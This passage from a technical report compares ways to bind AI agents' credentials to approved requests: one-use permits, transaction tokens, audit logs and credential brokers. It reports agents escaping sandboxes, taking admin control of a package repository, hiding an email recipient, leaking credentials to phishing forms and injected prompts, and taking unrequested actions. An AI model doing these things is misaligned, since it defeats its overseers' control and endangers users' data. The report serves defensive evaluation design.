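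It also matters who writes the text that the approver reads. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. In one test, a user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the agent's request when they read its own description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused it when they read the card. Across all the tests, the card raised the share of attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked similar to attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The researchers tested no human approvers, so these figures are weak evidence of how often people would notice an attack.

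Approving a request on a separate phone brought no measurable benefit over approving it in a prompt that trusted software displayed on the agent's own host. An evaluator should be careful with that result, because OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machine that hosted their sandboxes.

Several other 2026 designs also bind permission to an exact request.

- *AGATE* (2026) ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, a session, an expiry time and a number of remaining uses. If the agent changes a recipient, it needs a new approval.
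- *Approval Laundering* (2026) binds seven fields, including the principal, the agent and a hash of the arguments, and keeps the resulting token on the server, where the agent cannot copy it. Its pilot version creates the token without confirming that a person has approved anything.
- *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) issues a short-lived token for one action on one resource. The receiver reports back when an agent uses it, so the issuer learns which permissions led to actions.
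- *Agenra* (2026) proves that every protected action uses up an unused permit, issued earlier in the same task, for exactly that operation and those arguments. The proof assumes that the issuer is trustworthy and that every action passes through the checker.

Compared with the coarse token, a one-use permit of this kind changes the outcome for three of the five libfoo requests, assuming that the repository requires run 17's signature in both cases.

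| Request | With run 17's signature only | With a one-use permit from the evaluator as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Download libfoo 2.1 | Accepted | Accepted once |
| 2. Write a file to the repository | Accepted | Refused |
| 3. Read another company's data with a found token | Accepted if the found token still works | Accepted if the found token still works |
| 4. Repeat the download from another run | Refused, unless run 17 helps | Refused once run 17 has used the permit |
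| 5. Download libfoo 2.1 to extract a forbidden answer | Accepted | Accepted |

For Request 4, run 17 could still give its permit away before using it, but then it could not do the download itself.

### Transaction tokens inside one organisation

A request to a large service usually triggers further requests inside it. The repository's public front end might query a lookup service for the location of libfoo, and the lookup service might then request the file from a storage service. If the storage service accepts the lookup service's requests without checking them, a fault or an intruder in the lookup service could change the request undetected.

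*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a signed, short-lived token that fixes the details of a request as it passes between services. The token is valid only in one trust domain, a group of systems with common security rules. Each domain has a single transaction token service that issues these tokens. The current IETF draft, dated 30 July 2026, has working group consensus but is not yet a standard.

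For the libfoo download, the process would work as follows.

1. The repository's front end receives run 17's request and checks its access token.
2. It sends the access token and the details of the request to the transaction token service.
3. That service authenticates the front end, decides what to grant and signs a transaction token.
4. The front end calls the lookup service and sends the transaction token in its own header.
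5. The lookup service checks the token's signature, trust domain and expiry, and passes it on unchanged to the storage service, which makes the same checks.

| Claim | Field name | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | txn | A unique value |
| Subject | sub | Agent run 17 |
| Trust domain | aud | The repository's internal systems |
| Purpose | scope | Download packages |
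| Fixed details | tctx | Download, libfoo, version 2.1 |
| Circumstances | rctx | The network address the request came from |
| Requesting service | req_wl | The repository's front end |
| Expiry | exp | Five minutes after issue |

If the lookup service requests a different package, the storage service can compare that request with the fixed details and refuse it. The draft recommends including these details but does not require it, and leaves their use up to each service. For an upload, the details would also have to include a hash of the file, or the credential would not restrict the file's content.

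A transaction token can work more than once. Tulshibagwale and colleagues suggest that each service record the transaction identifiers it receives and reject repeats. This has the same practical difficulty as recording DPoP's unique identifiers.

Transaction tokens preserve what the front end accepted, whether or not the evaluator permitted it. If run 17 uses its coarse token to write a file, the transaction token service may issue a token whose fixed details accurately describe that write. The draft requires the new token's scope to stay within the original's, but the original allowed writing. To prevent this, the service would also have to check the request against the task limits before issuing a token. An evaluator who runs the repository, as OpenAI ran its copy of Artifactory, could arrange that.

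*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the design to chains of agents. The extended token can record the agent now acting, the agent that started the chain, and the number of agents involved. Before calling another service, an agent should get a replacement token that updates these fields. The replacement cannot change the transaction identifier or the subject, and can only narrow the scope.

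This is hard to reconcile with the main draft, which warns that replacing transaction tokens may defeat their purpose. Raut's scheme also depends on agents requesting replacements. If an agent doesn't, the token still names the previous agent and the count is too low. Raut's proposal is an individual draft that expires on 23 November 2026, and it has less standing than the main draft.

### What AIP's tokens bind

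*AIP* calls its tokens "invocation-bound", an invocation being one use of a tool. The person or system that gives the authority signs the token's first block, which lists the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a limit on further delegation. Each agent that passes the authority on adds a signed block that can only narrow that authority. The last agent can add a record of the result.

The checks are fast, adding 0.22 milliseconds to a tool call over MCP on a single machine. Creating, delegating and verifying tokens took 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time of about 2.7 seconds, in a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

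AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in its security test, while ordinary signed tokens stopped 400. The test repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each. A signature check should have the same outcome every time, so the repetitions add little and the result is closer to six out of six. Ordinary tokens missed the two kinds of attack that broke AIP's own rules, which limit the number of delegations and require a stated reason for each.

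None of the six attacks used a valid token to make an unapproved request of a permitted kind. The paper's example token lets an agent use a search tool with a budget of 100 cents, but does not specify the search. *aiAuthZ* (2026) observes that AIP has no policy on the arguments an agent may send out. Anyone who captures a token can reuse it until it expires, and the receiver does not track the agent's total spending. AIP is therefore better evidence that receivers can check delegation on every call with little overhead than that they can bind a token to one call.

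### When the target changes after approval

A request can stay as the evaluator approved it while its target changes. Suppose the evaluator approves the download of libfoo 2.1 at noon, and at 12:01 somebody replaces the file that the repository stores under that name. Run 17's request at 12:02 has the same address and body, and both signatures verify, so the agent receives a file that nobody approved.

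Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found versions of it across a survey of 39 papers and describes the fault as authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever". One of those papers introduced TOCTOU-Bench, which has 66 tasks in which an agent may act on out-of-date information. Rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and merging the check and the action into one step reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8%.

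For a download, the evaluator can approve a hash of the file as well as its name. The client hashes the file it receives and discards it if the hashes differ. This works for a published version of a package, which should never change, but not for a page that changes every hour.

An upload request can include a condition, such as that the server should replace the report only if it is still the version the evaluator saw. The standard HTTP header If-Match expresses this condition, and run 17 and the approval service can both sign the header. The repository must compare versions and write the file in one step, or somebody could change the report in between.

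The receiver can also check the target. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that works out which object a name refers to before it authorises an operation, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object. This would help if a file name were redirected to another file after approval.

### Delay and routine consent

Software can approve individual requests quickly. Open Agent Passport, a system *aiAuthZ* uses as a comparison, checks each tool call against a written policy, with a reported median decision time of 53 milliseconds. At that speed, checking the roughly 1,800 actions that Opus 4.7 took before it found the real company would have taken about a minute and a half, compared with five hours for a person spending ten seconds on each.

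People also tend to approve requests out of habit when they receive many. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that floods its approver with requests, and it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against ASU, which limits such floods. The approver was a model of a person, so the exact rate means little, but binding each approval to an exact request does not help if the approver has stopped reading the requests.

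One-use permits also add some delay. With Agenra, a tool call that fails still uses up its permit, so run 17 would need a new approval after a dropped connection. This is inconvenient for a download, but sensible for an upload that may have succeeded before the connection failed.

An evaluator can avoid most of this by having software approve requests that clearly fall within the task limits, and asking a person only about actions that are hard to undo or that affect somebody else's system. The limits must then be precise enough for software to check. Stating them to the agent may also reduce unnecessary requests. In an experiment Rashidi describes, Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not state what it was authorised to do, and in none when the prompt did.

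### Reading three accepted requests from a log

Suppose run 17 sends the repository three requests, and an investigator later has to decide which were authorised. Request binding is still being tested, so the repository records permits but accepts any request with a valid token. An ordinary access log would look like this.

| Time | Account | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:05 | Run 17 | POST /downloads | Success |
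| 12:04:31 | Run 17 | PUT /files/notes.txt | Success |
| 12:09:48 | Run 17 | PUT /reports/run-17 | Success |

The log shows what run 17 was able to do, but not which package the agent downloaded, because that was in the body, or whether anyone permitted the three requests. The notes file looks a little odd, but an agent might well have permission to save notes.

A fuller record adds what the evaluator's approval service decided before each request, and a digest (a hash) of the request that arrived. The digests shown here are shortened.

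| Field | 12:00:05 | 12:04:31 | 12:09:48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantor | The evaluator | None | The evaluator |
| Task identifier | libfoo-17 | libfoo-17 | libfoo-17 |
| Permitted action | Download libfoo 2.1 once | None | Upload one approved report |
| Digest of the approved request | a41f | None | 7c1e |
| Digest of the request received | a41f | 93d0 | e28b |
| Approval service's decision | Approved | Never asked | Approved |
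| Repository's decision | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The download was authorised because the evaluator approved a request with the same digest for the same task. Writing to the notes file was within the agent's technical reach because run 17's token allowed it, but the agent never asked for permission and nobody gave it.

The report is harder to judge. The evaluator approved an upload to that address, so a log without digests would make the request look authorised. The digests show that run 17 sent a different file from the one approved, but not whether the agent had corrected a spelling mistake or replaced the whole report. The investigator needs to compare the two files to find out, so the evaluator should keep copies of both where the agent cannot change them.

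The task identifier matters most when an evaluator runs several exercises at once, because without it an agent could use an approval from one exercise to justify the same action in another. The grantor field records who gave permission, so the investigator can ask whether that person had the right to give it.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the whole sequence from the user's request to the outcome, with hashes in place of the user's text to protect private information. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid services from logging complete transaction tokens, because anyone who read the log could reuse them. A hash of the token is enough to match the log entry with the issuer's records.

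The agent should not write these records itself. In AIP, the agent that did the work signs the record of the result, so the signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true. Open Agent Passport signs its records and links each to the previous one with a hash, which makes later changes easier to detect. A grantor field may also be empty because of a fault in the approval service. Before concluding that nobody permitted the notes file, the investigator should confirm that the service was working at 12:04 and ask the evaluator.

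## Keeping credentials outside the agent with a broker

Most of the designs so far leave the agent holding something it could misuse, lose or give away, even if it is only a single-use token. A credential broker is a service that holds credentials outside the agent's environment and uses them on the agent's behalf after checking the request. The agent never receives a repository token, for example, so it can't post the token to a message board.

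### What happened when agents held secrets

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose agents can read files, browse the web and run commands on their owner's computer. In one test, they made a website for a fictional pie business and told an agent to fill in the site's inquiry form. The agent put its entire store of credentials, including passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens, in the email address field. Its system prompt had mentioned a credential management tool, but nobody had told it to reveal anything.

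The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety restrictions, so this is weak evidence about the models that AI laboratories evaluate. Kirk and Daly found that agents running on Claude models often noticed risky requests, but they describe single episodes and give no rates. Their employer, Okta, sells identity products for AI agents.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving the coding agent Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to an outside address 24 times. The researcher wrote the prompt to succeed, so 96% is not a typical rate. But the model's safeguards depended largely on recognising what the user wanted, and the malicious instruction came from the user.

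Code running beside an agent can also obtain credentials without the model revealing them. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports research by Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust, which sells security products. Garcia studied an AWS service that runs agents' code in a sandbox. Customers can attach a role to the sandbox, which gives it temporary AWS credentials. Garcia found that untrusted input could be used to run commands in the sandbox and obtain those credentials.

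AWS fixed the flaw, Garcia got around the fix, and AWS released another fix in July. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) and *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) confirm that the sandbox could run unintended commands. The sandbox confined the code but also held the credentials. The research showed that an attack was possible, but not that anyone had carried one out against a customer.

### One request from start to finish

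If the evaluator places a broker between run 17's sandbox and the package repository and blocks every other route out, the libfoo download could work as follows.

1. Run 17's client sends the broker a request for libfoo 2.1. The request contains no repository credential, only a run token that nothing except the broker accepts.
2. The broker identifies the run from that token, or from the network connection that the evaluator set up for the sandbox.
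3. It looks up the grant that the evaluator has stored for run 17, which permits one download of libfoo 2.1 before 12:15. It compares the request's method, address and body with the grant. If they do not match, it refuses, and the repository never receives the request.
4. It takes the repository token from its own store and attaches it.
5. It forwards the request to the repository, which makes its usual checks.
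6. It removes any credentials from the reply and passes the package to the agent.

Only the third step compares the request with what the evaluator permitted. A broker can leave it out and still keep the token hidden.

Some brokers give the agent a short-lived token and let it contact the receiver directly. This is simpler to run because the broker doesn't have to relay or interpret the agent's traffic. However, the broker checks the agent's access only once, and the agent can then use the token for anything it allows until it expires. The AWS sandbox's temporary credentials had this weakness. A broker that never releases the credential can check each request. It also lets the evaluator stop run 17 by deleting the run's grant, even if the repository token remains valid for hours.

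### Brokers that check the destination

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to keep other companies' credentials outside an agent's environment and to use a broker where possible. It warns that code written by the agent can read any secret a developer puts inside the environment. Anthropic likewise asks its evaluation partners to keep the keys for its models outside the sandbox.

Both companies offer brokers that use placeholders. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* defines a vault as a collection of one user's credentials for outside services. A program in the sandbox reads a meaningless string in place of its key and puts that string in its requests. The broker replaces the string with the real key as each request leaves the sandbox.

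Before replacing the string with the secret, the broker checks whether the destination is on the credential's list of permitted hosts and whether the string is in a part of the request where the developer has allowed replacement. The default allows replacement in both the headers and the body, but allowing it only in the headers is safer because agents often assemble the body from material they are working on. Developers can also choose not to list any hosts, but Anthropic points out that the sandbox's own network rules are then the only limit on where the secret can go.

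In OpenAI's hosted shell, which lets a model run commands in a container, the model sees only a name such as $API_KEY, and a separate program supplies the real value only for approved domains. OpenAI doesn't describe any check on the request's method, the rest of its address or its content. OpenClaw now has a proxy, off by default, that replaces a placeholder with the real secret only in requests to the host the owner has chosen for that secret.

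A broker of this kind could have prevented the leak in Okta's test. The agent would have had only placeholders to type into the form, and the pie website would not have been on the list of permitted hosts.

Placeholders do not work for a program that uses its secret to sign requests, because it will sign with the placeholder and the receiver will reject the signature. DPoP proofs and signed web requests therefore need a broker that can sign them itself.

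### A hidden secret with the same reach

Suppose a broker attaches the coarse libfoo token to every request that run 17 sends to the repository. The agent cannot read the token, but the repository accepts its request to write a file because the token is attached. The agent's technical reach at the repository is the same as if it held the token.

Let C be the set of requests that the credential makes possible, H the requests addressed to approved hosts, and G the requests that the evaluator has granted. The agent's reach with the credential is then:

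Through a broker that only injects the credential: C ∩ H

Through a broker that also enforces the grant: C ∩ H ∩ G

The libfoo token works only at the repository, which is an approved host, so C lies entirely within H and checking the destination removes nothing from C. A broker that injects credentials is a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to do whatever the agent asks.

OpenAI's package repository was also an intermediary with more access than the agents it served. It was meant to fetch packages, but agents used its other functions to build message boards, even after OpenAI took away their shared credential. Similarly, moving a credential into a broker achieves little if the broker will carry out any request the credential allows.

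Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine's network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs. Someone outside the company showed that instructions planted in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, using a key the attacker supplied. The proxy checked only the destination, so it allowed the upload.

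Anthropic now regards an approved domain as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent access to every function on that domain. A new proxy in the virtual machine lets requests reach Anthropic's service only if they carry the machine's own session token. This stopped uploads that used a stranger's key, though the agent can presumably still use any function that the session token allows.

The gap is common in software for building agents. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they limited which tools an agent could call but did not by default authorise each call.

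### Brokers that check the request

Claude Code on the web runs each coding session in its own sandbox. The git program in the sandbox holds a credential for a proxy that Anthropic built. The proxy checks that credential and the contents of the git operation, for example to make sure the agent sends changes only to the branch (a separate line of work) chosen for the session. It then attaches the real GitHub token. Anthropic also lists audit logging among the session's controls.

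The proxy considerably reduces the agent's reach. The user's GitHub token might allow changes to every branch of every project they own, but through the proxy the agent can change only one branch. The check as described does not cover the quality or purpose of the code, so the agent could still send harmful code to that branch.

The proxy can enforce this limit because it can parse git requests. A package repository or a bank would need different rules, and somebody would have to update them whenever the service changed. This is probably why general-purpose products tend to check only the destination, which works the same way for any website.

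Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a design that combines brokering with request binding. The user approves a standard description of one operation. A custodian that holds the credentials checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation.

### How MiniScope chooses and enforces permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a broker that works out which permissions a task needs. The agent starts with none.

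1. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it wants to make to services such as Gmail.
2. MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan. If the agent lacks any of them, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow a scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it.
3. MiniScope gives the agent a session token.
4. The agent attaches this token to each call. MiniScope checks that the session's permissions cover the type of call, then forwards the call with the user's real credential.

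The agent never receives the real credential. If it did, it could submit a harmless plan, receive the credential, and then use it for something else.

To find the smallest set, MiniScope first arranges each service's scopes in a hierarchy. If every method (a type of call) that scope A allows is also among those that scope B allows, B is above A. The solver then chooses scopes to

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call.

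Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of methods that v allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the smallest total, because several scopes may cover the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorised in more than one way.

Counting the methods a scope allows doesn't show whose data those methods can reach. MiniScope's hierarchy treats a scope for reading public calendar events as equivalent to one for reading events on calendars the user owns, because both allow the same methods, though most users would care about the difference. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solver's best answer is the only one.

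The researchers tested MiniScope on the interfaces of ten real applications, including Slack, Dropbox and Zoom, each with 32 to 247 methods. A language model wrote the user requests, because few real ones are public. The researchers then compared MiniScope's choice of scopes with those of five other language models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the best set 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. The best set is the one that MiniScope's own rule ranks first, which favours MiniScope. Much stronger models are also now available.

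Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to connectors, the links that let ChatGPT and Claude use other services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although its advertised functions only read them.

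MiniScope made tasks take 1% to 6% longer, according to the paper's abstract, or up to 7% longer, according to its introduction. For tasks that involved several applications, the average time rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds with MiniScope, and to 20.5 seconds when a language model chose the scopes instead. These times exclude the wait for a user to answer MiniScope's questions.

The wait for a user's confirmation could matter more than the computing time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Anthropic found that people using Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts became more frequent. An evaluator can avoid these prompts by writing the grant before the run.

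The evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort, but did not test the system against attacks. Surapani and colleagues suggest also reporting how often such systems refuse legitimate actions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope does not stop an agent from misusing a scope it already has, for instance by changing the details of a permitted type of call. With permission to read packages, the agent in run 17 could download any package through MiniScope, not only libfoo. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending MiniScope to check details such as the recipient of a Slack message, but warn that users might tire of approving them.

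The brokers therefore check quite different things before they use the real credential.

| Broker | What the agent holds | What the broker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vaults, for keys in the sandbox | A placeholder | The destination host, and whether the placeholder is in a permitted part of the request |
| OpenAI's hosted shell | A placeholder | The destination domain |
| Claude Code's git proxy | A credential for the proxy | That credential and the contents of the git operation, including the branch |
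| MiniScope | A session token | Whether the session's permissions cover the type of call |

### Replies that contain credentials

Even when a broker keeps a secret out of the agent's requests, the receiving service may send another secret back in its response. Anthropic warns that its placeholder system works only on outgoing traffic. If a program in the sandbox uses a stored secret to obtain a session token, that token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to exchange the secret for the token themselves and store the token in the vault.

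Several examples in OpenAI's documentation for its hosted shell have the model send a test secret to a public website that returns the request's headers. In some of them, the model must then report what it sees. OpenAI states that secrets do not appear in text visible to the model, but it does not describe a filter for replies. Without one, the website's reply would reveal the test secret. The Java version of the example requests only a status code and tells the model never to print headers or secrets, which is a sensible precaution but relies on the model obeying.

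A filter can search each reply for the secrets that the broker holds, though it may miss one that the receiver has reformatted. It can't search for a credential that the receiver has just created, like the year-long tokens that Artifactory gave to anonymous callers. To keep new credentials from the agent, the broker needs to identify the requests that create them, and either refuse those requests or keep the credentials in its own store.

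### The broker as a target

A broker puts credentials in one place that an evaluator would otherwise spread across many sandboxes. An agent that took control of the broker could use every run's credentials. Evaluators should take this risk seriously, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of Artifactory.

Anthropic reports that the well-established isolation software in its products held up, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. It recommends being wary of custom components. A broker written by an evaluator would be a custom component, and the more kinds of request it has to interpret, the more code it needs and the more room there is for mistakes. An enforcing broker limits agents better than an injecting one, but it may also contain more mistakes.

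The evaluator can limit the damage by giving the broker narrow, short-lived tokens and using a separate broker for each evaluation. Running the broker on a different machine from the agent would also help, because the agent would at least have to break into a second machine to reach the stored secrets. OpenClaw's proxy runs on the same machine as the commands it serves, so an agent that took over that machine could presumably reach the secrets.

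### Which run sent the request

When a broker uses one repository token for every run, the repository's log records the requests from all runs under the same account. OpenAI had this problem with its shared Artifactory credential, and it can recur with a broker even though no agent holds the token.

Anthropic's vaults help a developer keep track of which user an agent is working for, but not necessarily which agent acted. In a session with several agents, the vault's credentials apply to all of them, so the key sent with a request to an outside service does not identify which agent sent it.

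The broker can record which run sent each request if it can tell the runs apart. OpenClaw gives each run its own login for the proxy, and Cowork gives each session a token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own token. It would be better still for the broker to obtain a separate repository token for each run, with the run named as the token's subject. The repository's log would then also show which run sent each request, so an investigator would not have to rely on the broker's log alone.

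A run token is usually a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. If one run posts its token where another run can read it, the second run can use it and the broker will record the first run's name. Identifying runs by their network connections avoids this, as long as no agent can send traffic through another run's sandbox.

### The five requests through two brokers

Suppose two brokers each hold the coarse libfoo token. The first attaches it to every request addressed to the repository and lets other traffic through if the network rules allow it. The second identifies each run by its connection, enforces that run's grant, and is the only route out of the sandbox.

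| Request | Broker that only injects the credential | Broker that enforces the task's grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Download libfoo 2.1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2. Write a file to the repository | Accepted | Refused |
| 3. Read another company's data with a found token | Accepted if the network rules allow it and the found token still works | Refused |
| 4. Repeat the download from another run | Accepted if that run can also use the broker | Refused, unless run 17 helps |
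| 5. Download libfoo 2.1 to extract a forbidden answer | Accepted | Accepted |

Before the exercise, the evaluator can test for the weakness in Request 2 by trying to write a harmless file through the broker. This follows Zhou and Zhang's recommendation that access control tests examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what agents actually did. If an agent never tries to write a file, the log may be clean even though the broker would have allowed the write.

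In Request 3, the agent supplies the credential itself, so the first broker has nothing to attach or withhold. Blocking unfamiliar hosts is not enough if the other company keeps its data at the same repository, because the request then goes to an approved host with somebody else's key, much like the upload in the Cowork incident. The second broker should refuse any request that arrives with a credential the agent supplied.

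In Request 4, the other run no longer needs to copy a repository token, because the first broker will use the token for any run it serves. The second broker refuses the request because it finds no matching grant. Run 17 could still download libfoo and pass the file on, unless the evaluator also blocks communication between sandboxes.

In Request 5, a broker that handles replies could remove the forbidden answer from the package before the agent receives it, although neither broker can detect the agent's purpose. This would be useful when the evaluator doesn't control the repository. Removing the answer would change the file's hash, so any approval tied to a hash would have to use the hash of the edited copy.
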